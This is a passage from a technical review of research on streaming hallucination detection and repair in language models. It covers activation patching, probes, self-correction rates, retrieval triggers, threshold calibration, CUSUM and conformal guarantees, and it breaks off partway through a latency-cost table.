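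Akarlar then used activation patching, which copies the hidden state at one layer and step from one run into another. A state from a correct run corrected a false continuation in 33.3% of trials at the best layer, compared with 10.4% when the model generated again without patching. A state from a false run made up to 87.5% of correct continuations false. Akarlar concludes that a model easily enters a false continuation and has difficulty recovering from it.

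The apparent imbalance may have more to do with the prompts. If a fresh attempt is correct only 10.4% of the time, almost any disturbance of a correct run is likely to produce output that isn't correct. Akarlar compares the 87.5% with the 10.4%, but it should be compared with how often a fresh attempt is false.

The timing result is the most relevant to streaming detectors. At layer 20, patching corrected 7 of 24 false runs (29.2%) at the first step and only 3 of 24 (12.5%) by the third. This suggests that a correction has to come almost immediately, but the drop is no larger than the variation between repeats. Akarlar tested the same layer at the first step in two other experiments and got 5 and 3 successes.

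Patching also leaves the words written so far in place, whereas rollback removes them. Even if a model does commit early to a false continuation, deleting the first false word returns it to a point where a true one was still possible. That would rarely help with some prompts about invented things, such as the "Edict of Valstrom", for which 19 or 20 of the 20 continuations were false. The question itself explains those errors, without any earlier error.

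### Errors in long reasoning

Errors have more opportunity to spread in a chain of reasoning than in a biography, but the model also has more opportunity to correct them. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 chains, treating each sentence as a step. Claude 4.5 labeled each step for whether it introduced an error and, separately, for whether the reasoning up to that point had gone wrong.

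For a small DeepSeek model, 14% of steps introduced an error, but the reasoning up to that point was wrong at 28% of steps. For a Llama model, the figures were 39% and 59%. Many steps were therefore sound in themselves but belonged to reasoning that an earlier error had made wrong, and a detector that judges each step alone can miss them.

Lu and colleagues trained probes to predict both labels from the model's hidden states. In their examples, the score for the whole chain rose quickly after an error and fell only after several corrective steps. Some isolated slips raised the score for only one step. The method may partly explain the slow recovery, because the researchers discarded chains whose labels changed in ways they considered illogical. They mention a "severe logical epiphany", which presumably means a sudden recovery with no visible reason.

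How well models recover from an error depends on the task. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), on tasks that reward step-by-step work, models trained to reason reached the right answer after a detected failure two to three times as often as ordinary models. On one test of logical pattern matching, the ordinary models recovered better. A system that stops at the first faulty step would lose the right answers that a model could have reached by recovering on its own.

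Another reason to act early, even if errors don't multiply, is that they can become harder to check. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a chain of AI agents, each working on the previous agent's text. A false figure starts as a plain number that a program can compare with a reference value, but later becomes part of a story or conclusion that is much harder to check. Checking at every handover left 42 percentage points fewer false claims in the result than using the same tools only at the end. The first check alone caught 75% of all false claims. Although a single answer has no handovers, a false number in it can also turn into a conclusion a few sentences later.

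The probes of Lu and colleagues also had the most trouble catching early errors. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, recall was about a third in the first part of a chain and more than 80% in the last, while about 75% of alarms were correct throughout. Lu and colleagues attribute the low early recall to weaker evidence and fewer errors at the start. At that threshold, most early errors would raise no alarm, although they have the most text left to affect.

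## Whether a model can repair its own errors without outside evidence

The detector's alarm does not supply the right words, so a repair without outside evidence depends on what the model knows. If the model gives the wrong birth year for a person, it may have learned the right year and failed to use it, or it may never have learned the right year.

When a task requires no factual recall, knowing where an error is can be enough for a model to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, asked five models to find the first mistake in worked solutions to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. GPT-4 did best, but it found the mistake, or correctly reported none, in only 53% of cases. Human annotators almost always agreed on where the mistake was. When the researchers gave a model the location and had it resume from there, results improved on all five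 tasks. A small trained classifier also located mistakes better than a large model prompted to do so. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models have the same difficulty finding the first wrong step in students' solutions.

A question about a birth year doesn't contain the information needed to answer it, unlike a request to sort a list of words. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a perfect error detector helps when that information is missing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, without any documents. The researchers used the answer key to make the models revise only wrong answers, for up to two rounds. GPT-4 went from 49 right answers to 59 and GPT-3.5 from 26 to 29, so they repaired 20% and 4% of their errors, respectively. On grade-school mathematics,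 GPT-3.5 repaired 35% of its errors.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports figures for a real detector. Probes flag doubtful entities in long answers by Gemma-3-12B, and the same model then decides, without a search, whether to keep, retract or correct each one. The probes caught 56% of the false entities. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%, so it corrected about one in eight of all its false entities. It achieved this after training for the task, and with the system picking the best of 32 attempts each time. Even the training depended on outside evidence, because a larger model with web search had produced the labels.

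### The same loop with and without evidence

Kang and colleagues tested Ever, the loop that checks and rewrites each sentence, with evidence introduced at different points, which allows a closer comparison. The table shows the factual precision of biographies, in percent.

| Model | Alone | Loop, model answers its own checks | Loop, search for each check | Search before writing, no loop | Search before writing, plus loop |
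|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.8 | 46.7 | 76.9 | 79.4 | 86.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.3 | 47.5 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 87.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.8 | 75.2 | 94.5 | 92.7 | 95.8 |

GPT-3.5 gained 3.4 points when it answered its own check questions and 22.7 when search results informed the answers. Self-questioning without evidence therefore produced about 15% of the gain that the loop produced with it. For the Llama models, the share was 18% to 25%. Early timing alone does not account for even this smaller gain, because the loop also gives the model a second look at each claim.

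The fourth column gives the strongest reason to doubt that the alarm explains the gains. With search results in the prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote the biography in one pass, without checking, and came within two points of its score with the loop. Both Llama models did better this way than with the loop. Adding the loop on top of search results in the prompt raised GPT-3.5's score by another 3.1 points and the Llamas' by about 7, but those gains combine the effects of timing, checking and extra searches. Llama 2 7B with search results also beat GPT-3.5 without them, even when GPT-3.5 used self-questioning.

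Retrieval has a built-in advantage on this test. FActScore grades biographies against Wikipedia, and a Google search for a person with a Wikipedia page will often return that page. The model may be copying from the same document the grader uses.

Kang and colleagues attribute much of Ever's success to correcting each sentence before the model writes the next. They compare it with RARR, which also searches for evidence but edits the finished text, and which scored 74.3% with GPT-3.5, 20 points below Ever. Timing seems unlikely to explain a gap that large, because falsifying the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies had little effect on the rest. RARR is also designed to preserve the original text, while Ever rewrites any sentence that the evidence doesn't support. Isolating the effect of timing would require applying Ever's searches and rewrites to a finished draft.

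The results from Prasad and colleagues are more favorable to acting early. Their system reduced false claims by 58%. Of those 58 points, 13 came from the repairs themselves, 10 from the effect of training on the model's ordinary writing, and 35 from placing the retractions and corrections in the text while the model was still writing, after which it made fewer false claims. The last effect is surprisingly large, and stopping errors from spreading may not be the main reason for it. A visible retraction also gives the model an example of caution to follow, and these answers contained 7% fewer claims.

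On HotpotQA, Ever's gains again came mostly from evidence. GPT-3.5 gave the exact answer to 32.6% of questions alone, 34.7% with Ever's loop using self-questioning, and 42.3% when the loop used evidence for its checks. IRCoT, which uses each reasoning step to search for the next passage, reached 48.4%, and adding Ever's loop raised this to 51.4%. The loop with evidence and IRCoT scored almost the same on word overlap with the reference answers (58.1% and 57.8%), so some of their six-point gap in exact answers may come from phrasing.

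### Knowledge that the running text missed

Self-questioning did help, though, because a model can answer a direct question correctly even after getting the same fact wrong in a longer response. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili et al., 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked separately where she was born.

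Their method, Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), exploits this difference with a single model and no search:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers each question in a fresh prompt that does not contain the draft.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a revised version.

The third step matters because a model with its draft in the prompt tends to repeat it. The factual precision of Llama 65B's biographies rose from 55.9% to 60.8% when the model answered the questions with the draft in the prompt, and to 63.7% when it answered them separately. Adding an explicit comparison in the fourth step raised it to 71.4%. A streaming system could likewise leave the flagged sentence out of the prompt used to check it.

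For lists like the one of politicians, only about 17% of the names Llama gave were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. These percentages measure different things, since naming a politician from a given city is harder than recalling where a given politician was born. They still suggest that a good deal of knowledge went unused.

CoVe uses that knowledge differently depending on the task. On questions with several short answers, the share of expected answers that the model found rose from 38% to 46%, so it recovered facts missing from its first attempt. On lists, it mostly deleted names, cutting the average number of wrong ones from 2.95 to 0.68 and of right ones from 0.59 to 0.38. Biographies shrank from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3, which works out to a loss of roughly four false facts and half a true one.

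Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, and in some examples the model agreed with whatever the question stated. Ever uses yes-or-no questions, so its self-questioning scores may understate what a model can do without evidence. With Llama 65B, Ever scored 72.9% and CoVe scored 71.4%, but the two papers used different models to grade the facts, so the difference means little.

Newer models have much more unused knowledge to recover. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears. It counts the fact as known only if the model also answers differently worded questions about it in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.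 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but, without reasoning first, failed to recall a quarter to a third of them.

Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. An alarm could therefore prompt the model to think longer about one name or date, without a search. This is less promising for small models, since even the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had not encoded 23% of the facts. It is also less promising for facts outside Wikipedia, which is probably the text that models learn best.

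CoVe cannot catch an error that the model makes consistently. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the method can confirm a wrong answer when it has no external data. In the biography test, the search-based system PerplexityAI was still more accurate than CoVe on the rarest facts.

### Revising without an alarm

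In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews its own answer without outside feedback. Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models usually got worse when they did this without access to the correct answers. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 49% to 43% on HotpotQA and from 95.5% to 89% on grade-school mathematics. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which instructing a model to criticize itself succeeded on general tasks, but it found that self-correction did work with reliable external feedback or large-scale training.

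Later results are more mixed. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that even models without special training in reasoning can recover from errors that researchers insert into their reasoning. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction improved results on complex tasks with or without external sources, though the results were steadier with them.

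Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, explains why the outcome varies so much. If A is a model's accuracy before revision, the change in accuracy is

(1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. An accurate model has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct, so revision can lower its accuracy even when the recovery rate is much higher than the harm rate. On BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-70B was right 89% of the time before revision. It then corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell because this produced 122 corrections and 159 new errors. At those rates, revision helps only a model whose initial accuracy is below about 87%.

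Across 29 open-weight models, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Among models trained to reason, Phi-4-reasoning-plus made 27 corrections and 31 new errors on mathematics, although a length limit cut off many of its reasoning traces. A distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model gained 6.5 points.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that revision works best when a model can check an answer against the question itself. One of their tasks was to find values that make a logical formula true, which is hard to do but easy to verify. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on this task from 75.6% to 93.6% and made none of its right answers wrong. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning,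 its accuracy rose only from 11% to 13.5%, and more than three quarters of its originally right answers became wrong. That looks more like guessing again than correcting errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 16% of its wrong answers on this test but changed 27% of its right ones to wrong ones.

A model can't use the question to check most claims in a biography, such as dates. Ryu and colleagues tried Self-Refine on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The precision of biographies rose by 0.8 to 3.6 points, but on Natural Questions, which asks for short factual answers, word overlap with the reference fell by 2.2 to 4.3 points. A model can make a biography more precise by removing doubtful claims, which it can't do with a short answer.

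### How an alarm changes the odds

In all of these tests the model had to find its own errors or revise everything. A detector limits revision to flagged text, which improves the odds considerably. In the 40-entity example, revising all 32 true and 8 false entities pays only if the recovery rate is more than four times the harm rate. If the system revises only flagged entities, 5.6 false ones and 3.2 true ones, the recovery rate need only exceed 57% of the harm rate. With Gemini's rates from Humanity's Last Exam, revising everything would do serious damage, while revising only flagged entities would roughly break even. (This assumes the same rates for flagged text. A true claim that triggers an alarm may be one the model is unsure of, and therefore easier to spoil.)

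Zhang's results show the same effect with a trained classifier that decides whether to revise each answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ without revision, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% when the classifier chose which answers to revise. But the classifier could also prevent useful revisions. On causal inference, Qwen3-Coder-30B's score rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer, but didn't improve with the classifier. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't prove that the test data were separate from the data used for tuning.

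How the system words the alarm also affects the harm rate. Zhang tested five revision instructions on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, a neutral one did so the least, and more forceful requests to switch answers added more errors than corrections. Current models can still be very easy to sway. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test with questions about images, Claude Sonnet 5 gave in to a challenge in 66% to 71% of cases, depending on the question. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 20% to 53% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 5% to 12%. A prompt that tells the model it is wrong invites the same behavior after a false alarm, though a detector's alarm doesn't have to be worded as a challenge.

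### Searching when the detector fires

If repair depends mostly on outside evidence, an alarm may be most useful as a signal to search for it. A false alarm does less damage when it triggers a search, because the evidence usually supports the original words, as it did in the loop Varshney and colleagues built.

*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) applies the idea to whole answers. The model first answers from memory, and the system searches only if an uncertainty score, computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, is above a threshold. On two sets of factual questions, raising the threshold let more questions skip the search, and the answers from memory became steadily less accurate, so the score does identify questions on which the model's memory is less reliable. For longer text, the review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* describes a version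 in which the model drafts the next sentence. If the draft contains low-confidence tokens, the system retrieves documents and the model writes the sentence again.

Triggers based on a model's confidence miss errors the model is confident about. For this reason, *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls internal confidence fundamentally unreliable and uses training data instead. Before the model writes, the system checks whether the question involves entities that are rare in a collection of 4 trillion tokens. During writing, it checks whether the entities in a new claim ever occur together there. If they never do, the model has probably invented the connection, so the system retrieves documents. Each lookup takes milliseconds.

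This should work well when the model invents a connection and less well when it misstates a real one. For example, the false claim about Rick Mahler's birthplace could pass because he died in that town.

### When the evidence fails

The review of training-free methods distinguishes failures in what the system searches for, which source it treats as reliable and which passage the model uses. Any of these can produce the same wrong answer. To tell them apart, a researcher can put a verified passage directly into the prompt, replace it with a plausible false one, or move it to a different position.

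Poor search results can be worse than none. GPT-3.5 did worse on TriviaQA questions when it answered from the supplied documents than when it answered without them. The search query can also bias the results toward a wrong answer. For TriviaQA, Ever searched Google using both the question alone and the question combined with the model's answer. If that answer is wrong, the second search is likely to return pages that mention it, and a careless checker may take the mention as support.

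Relevant evidence does not guarantee a repair either. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a verifier compared 7,926 claims with retrieved sources and flagged 3,014. A model tried to rewrite every flagged claim, but only 913 rewrites passed the final check. The system replaced another 459 claims with wording from the sources and dropped the remaining 1,642, more than half of those flagged.

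Some models fail to use outside evidence even when they receive it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether the web addresses in a model's citations work. With GPT-5.1, 0.6% of the addresses in the final answers were dead. The small model GPT-5-nano called the same tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the addresses were dead.

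A search may find no evidence about an obscure subject. Ever was about as precise for rarely viewed people as for famous ones, whereas RARR did not reduce errors for the rarely viewed. But Kang and colleagues measured rarity by visits to each person's Wikipedia page, so everyone in the test had a page. For a local official or small company without one, the search may return only people and firms with similar names. The system then has to abstain or rely on the model's memory, which is also weakest for rare subjects. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 85% of its encoded facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 63% from the least visited.

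Finally, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that Ever requires only that a reference support a claim, and that the reference may be false. If the model writes a correct date but the retrieved page has a wrong one, the loop labels the model's date false and changes it to match the page.

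## False alarms, missed errors and where to set the threshold

When the detector flags a true claim, stopping generation or deleting the text loses that claim, and rewriting without evidence can replace it with a false one. How often this happens depends on the detector, its trigger threshold, and how many of the model's claims are false.

### How accurate the best detectors are

The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained have some of the best published results for long answers. The table compares them with two signals that need no training, using LongFact questions and two Llama models. Both recall columns give recall at a 10% false alarm rate.

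| Detector | AUC, 8B model | Recall, 8B model | AUC, 70B model | Recall, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.74 | 29% | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 27% | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 59% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.89 | 68% | 0.90 | 72% |

The probes did about as well on medical questions they were not trained on. Asking the model whether a sentence in its own answer contains a hallucination worked much worse on long answers, with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.68. Han, Band and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* that a probe reading a single answer performs about as well as methods that need many samples. Badu reports a precision of 71.8% and a recall of 68.4% for tokens in false entities.

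AUC, or AUROC, measures how well a detector ranks false entities above true ones. It is the area under the curve of recall against false alarm rate across all thresholds. A live system uses one threshold, usually one with few false alarms, and AUC is a poor guide to recall at that threshold. On mathematics problems, the 70B model's adapter probe had a higher AUC than its linear probe (0.875 against 0.864) but caught fewer wrong solutions at a 10% false alarm rate (65% against 69%).

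An easy test also raises the AUC. For TriviaQA, the researchers kept only questions that the 70B model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none, leaving out those it got right only some of the time. On the remaining questions, the model's adapter probe reached an AUC of 0.98 and caught 95% of wrong answers. On SimpleQA, an adapter probe with a threshold of 0.5 halted more than half of the same model's correct answers.

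AUC also doesn't measure how early the alarm comes. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studies responses in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. A rule that fires only at the length limit has an almost perfect AUC, even though it fires too late to prevent any of the repetition. Probes on different layers of one model all had an AUC above 0.96, but at the same false alarm limit, the best layer's probe flagged seven times as much of the text just before the loop as the worst. Loops are easier to recognize than false names, so these numbers may not apply to factual errors. Detectors of factual errors can still be tested the same way, by fixing the threshold on one set of responses and measuring on another how early the first alarm comes.

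### What a 10% false alarm rate means in a long answer

At 70% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, 3.2 of the 8.8 alarms in the 40-entity example are false, or 36%.

If a detector has a 10% false alarm rate per entity and its false alarms are independent, only 1.5% of answers with 40 true entities and no errors will avoid a false alarm (0.9⁴⁰). False alarms probably cluster in some answers, so the real share would be higher. Under independence, raising that share to 90% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.26% per entity, and recall would then be well below 70%.

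The proportion of wrong alarms also depends on the model's accuracy. If a share e of the entities is false, the share of alarms that are wrong is

0.1 × (1 − e) / (0.1 × (1 − e) + 0.7 × e)

| False entities in the text | Correct alarms per 40 entities | False alarms per 40 entities | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 11.2 | 2.4 | 18% |
| 20% | 5.6 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 10% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 56% |
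| 5% | 1.4 | 3.8 | 73% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 4.0 | 93% |

The detector is equally good in every row. A threshold that works for a weak model can therefore produce mostly false alarms with a strong one. Detection may also get harder, since the probes that Obeso and colleagues tested were less accurate on text from larger models. They suggest this is because larger models state true facts that the smaller model behind the probe doesn't know.

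A stricter threshold gives fewer but more reliable alarms. In Prasad and colleagues' system, 85% of alarms were right and recall was 56%. Their counts imply about one false alarm per answer of 59 entities, or roughly 2% of the entities that were not false. The same probe had an AUC of 0.94 in validation, but that test supplied each entity's exact boundaries, which a live system has to detect.

Even at one false alarm per answer, the model changed or retracted some true entities. Before training, it kept 29% to 44% of the true entities that the probe had wrongly flagged. After training, it kept almost none of them, probably because the training rewarded corrections and retractions but never rewarded keeping a claim. By these figures, the system corrected or retracted about 3.1 false entities per answer, and wrongly changed or retracted about 0.9 true ones.

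### A trigger rule based on costs

Let p be the probability that a flagged claim is false, B the benefit of acting on a false claim, and H the harm of acting on a true one. Acting is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (B + H)

B and H differ between actions, so the threshold should too. In the table, a true claim scores 1 point, a missing claim 0, and a false claim −3.

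| Action | B | H | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Stop, with 10 entities still to come | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Rewrite with search results | 2.3 | 0.12 | 5% |
| Rewrite from memory | 0.64 | 1.08 | 63% |
| Mark as doubtful | 1.5 | 0.1 | 6% |

Deleting a false claim gains 3 points, and deleting a true one loses 1. Stopping has the same effect on the claim but also loses the rest of the answer. If 80% of the remaining entities are true, each adds 0.2 points on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 3), so ten add 2. With ten entities to come, stopping therefore gains only 1 point if the flagged claim is false and loses 3 if it is true. With 15 or more to come, stopping is never worthwhile. In a calculation, where later lines depend on earlier ones, stopping can avoid more than one error.

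Turning a false claim into a true one gains 4 points, and the reverse loses 4. The benefit of rewriting a false claim is 4 times the recovery rate, and the harm of rewriting a true one is 4 times the harm rate. The 4 cancels out, so the threshold doesn't depend on how serious an error is. The row for rewriting with search uses the rates from Varshney and colleagues' loop (57.6% and 3.1%), and the row for rewriting from memory uses Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates on Humanity's Last Exam (16% and 27%). A system with good search results can act on a slight suspicion if searching takes few enough resources, but a system that relies on memory needs much stronger evidence of an error.

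The values for marking are guesses, based on the assumptions that a mark undoes half the harm of a false claim and that an unnecessary mark takes a little of the reader's attention. Do and Geyer found no significant benefit from highlighting errors. If readers gain nothing from marks, B is zero and marking isn't justified at any threshold.

Correcting every token, which is equivalent to setting the threshold at zero, spoiled more than half of the correct answers in tests by Nielsen and colleagues. An appendix to *Token-Guard* bases each segment's limits on the average score of its tokens, so a segment of low-scoring tokens has lower limits.

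### Turning a score into a probability

The rule works only if p is a real probability. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the claims it scores at 0.3 are false. Expected calibration error measures how far a detector is from this by grouping claims with similar scores and averaging the gap between the score and the share that are false. For Badu's detector, the average gap was 14 percentage points before calibration. With a gap that large, a score of 0.25 could mean a risk of 11% or 39%.

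Researchers calibrate a detector by fitting a curve that converts each score into the error rate observed in labelled text. The curve keeps the claims in the same order, so calibration helps to set the threshold but doesn't make the detector better at separating true claims from false ones. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* reports that rescaling the scores did not change the evidence they carry per token, and a more flexible adjustment raised it by only 12%.

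A detector calibrated on one kind of text can be badly calibrated on another. Suppose its scores give the correct chance of error for text in which 20% of claims are false, and it is then used on a subject where only 5% are. If true claims and false claims each get the same spread of scores as before, a score of 50% now means a 17% chance of error. A system that deletes claims scoring above 25% would delete this claim, although its actual chance of error is below the threshold.

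*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) reports threshold failures in detectors for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. The detector with the best AUROC had a much lower F1 on one model because a threshold chosen on one set of questions did not work well on another. Another detector had an F1 of zero on one question set, although its scores still separated correct tokens from hallucinated ones.

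A threshold may become unsuitable partway through an answer. In Chakrabarti's data, semantic entropy was lower for later errors in a run than for the first, so a threshold set using first errors would miss more of the later ones.

### Errors in the labels

Calibration and all the accuracy figures depend on labels. Obeso and colleagues' labelling procedure caught only 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unaltered entities.

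The procedure correctly labelled every planted error it picked out, but it didn't pick out all of them. The probe's published recall excludes the errors the procedure missed. If the probe misses them too, a recall of 70% on labelled errors means it catches only about 56% of all errors.

The wrongly flagged entities may distort the results more. At these rates, the procedure would flag about 6.4 of the 8 false entities in the 40-entity example, but also about 5.1 of the 32 true ones. As a result, 44% of the entities labelled false would actually be true, and even a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of only about 60% at a 10% false alarm rate.

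The probe's measured recall is higher than that. The real test answers may contain more errors than the example, or the procedure may flag fewer entities by mistake in ordinary text. The probe may also have learned some of the procedure's mistakes, which would make it look better than it is.

When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, labelled some of the answers, the AUC rose by only about 0.01. The choice between the two labelling models therefore has little effect on the result, but both are Claude models and may share some mistakes. Prasad and colleagues checked each entity twice and treated it as undecided if the checks disagreed. This removes many random errors but not those that both checks make.

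### Waiting for more of the text

An alarm in the middle of an entity may be premature. If the model has written only "20" of "2002", the year could still be right. Prasad and colleagues avoid this by using two probes. One predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it. The other gives the entity a single score once it is complete, based on the hidden states of all its tokens. Waiting for the entity to end usually takes only a few extra tokens, since most entities are short.

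The benefit of waiting depends on which tokens carry the signal. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* reports that the first token of an unsupported passage is far easier to detect than later ones, with an AUC of about 0.8 for the first token and close to 0.5, or guessing, for the rest. Waiting adds little in such passages, but in a wrong date the last digits may matter most.

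Requiring several high scores in a row can also reduce false alarms, but it doesn't suit the entity probe, which is trained to give a high score to at least one token in each false entity. If only one token in a wrong year scores high, the alarm would not fire.

CUSUM, a method long used in industrial quality control, adds up evidence without requiring an unbroken run:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)))

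Here xₜ stands for the detector's measurements at token t, p₁ for their probability in false text and p₀ for their probability in sound text. A token raises the total if its measurements are more likely in false text and lowers it if they are more likely in sound text, but the total never falls below zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a limit h. Suppose h = 3 and the total is at zero. A token whose measurements are ten times as likely in false text adds 2.3, which is too little to trigger the alarm. If the next token's measurements are three times as likely in false text, it adds another 1.1 and the alarm goes off.

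*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* tests this approach on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, 943 of which contain a hallucination. It sets the thresholds to allow an average of one false alarm per 100 non-hallucinated tokens.

| Detector | Hallucinations caught | Average delay when caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token at a time | 31% | 30.8 tokens |
| Nonlinear, one token at a time | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
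| Recurrent network, simple threshold | 30% | 13.4 tokens |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

The fastest detector also caught the fewest hallucinations. If each miss counts as a delay until the end of the answer, the average delay rises to 56–66 tokens. About two-thirds of the speedup over the linear detector came from better scores for single tokens, and less than a quarter came from adding those scores up. In theory, a detector that made full use of the same measurements could react within about 1.3 tokens.

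One false alarm per 100 tokens is also a loose limit. The answers average about 120 tokens, so if false alarms are independent, only 30% of entirely sound answers would finish without one (0.99¹²⁰). Interrupting no more than 1% of sound answers would require about one false alarm per 12,000 tokens.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set the threshold by how many correct answers it would interrupt. They run the detector on n correct answers and count how many, k, would raise an alarm at any point. A threshold is acceptable if

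(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest acceptable share of interrupted answers. The system uses the most sensitive threshold that meets this condition. With 200 correct answers and a limit of 5%, up to 9 may raise an alarm.

This method, conformal risk control, keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, but an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that pushes the rate over the limit. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. If that share is 10%, the stricter version would allow only 4 alarms on the same 200 answers instead of 9, so the system would miss more errors.

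Schirmer and colleagues compared these simple thresholds with *E-valuator* (2025), which uses a sequential hypothesis test. At each step, the test estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are in a failed answer than in a successful one. If these estimates were exact, the ratio would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 during a successful answer, however long the answer is. But they are only estimates, and one version exceeded its false alarm limit at the 5% and 10% settings with one model.

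On mathematics problems, the sequential tests caught more wrong solutions, but the simple thresholds caught them earlier, about halfway through. The quality of the scores made a bigger difference than the choice between these methods. With a false alarm limit near 30%, detectors caught more than 90% of one model's wrong solutions when they used scores from a separate model trained to grade each step, and about half when they used the original model's own token probabilities.

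Two papers offer related guarantees for different problems. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) combines several detection scores for a finished answer while limiting the overall false alarm rate. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) limits the risk of stopping before an answer contains enough information, but an informative answer can still be false.

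A limit on the false alarm rate doesn't ensure that most alarms are right. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the mathematics problems, so about 900 of every 1,000 solutions would be correct. A 10% limit would allow 90 false alarms on those, compared with at most 100 correct alarms on the rest. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration answers resemble the ones the system will monitor.

For long factual text, it would be hard to find enough correct answers for calibration. If errors are independent and 20% of entities are false, only about one 40-entity answer in 7,500 contains no errors. The practical alternative is to set the limit per entity, much as Verifier-Guided Decoding does for objects in captions. Many correct answers would still trigger at least one false alarm.

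## What checking during generation costs in time and computation

The total time for an answer is the time spent generating text, checking it and responding to alarms. A more sensitive threshold triggers more alarms, and each one takes time to handle.

T = N × t + k × c + a × (r × t + s)

The finished text has *N* tokens, and the model takes time *t* to generate each one. The system runs *k* checks of length *c* and raises *a* alarms. At each alarm it discards *r* tokens, which wastes the time spent generating them, and it may run a search that takes time *s*.

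This example uses an answer of 500 tokens in 25 sentences, from a model that generates a token every 20 milliseconds, so writing takes 10 seconds. It assumes 8 alarms, close to the 8.8 in the 40-entity example. The probe checks every token. An alarm discards 10 tokens in the probe with rollback and the whole 20-token sentence in the other systems. The second model needs 0.12 seconds to check a sentence. A check with a search takes 3 seconds, a guess that allows for several model calls and a web query. The two systems that check every sentence also check the 8 rewritten ones, so each runs 33 checks.

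| System | Time for checks | Time for alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | 0 | 10.0 s |
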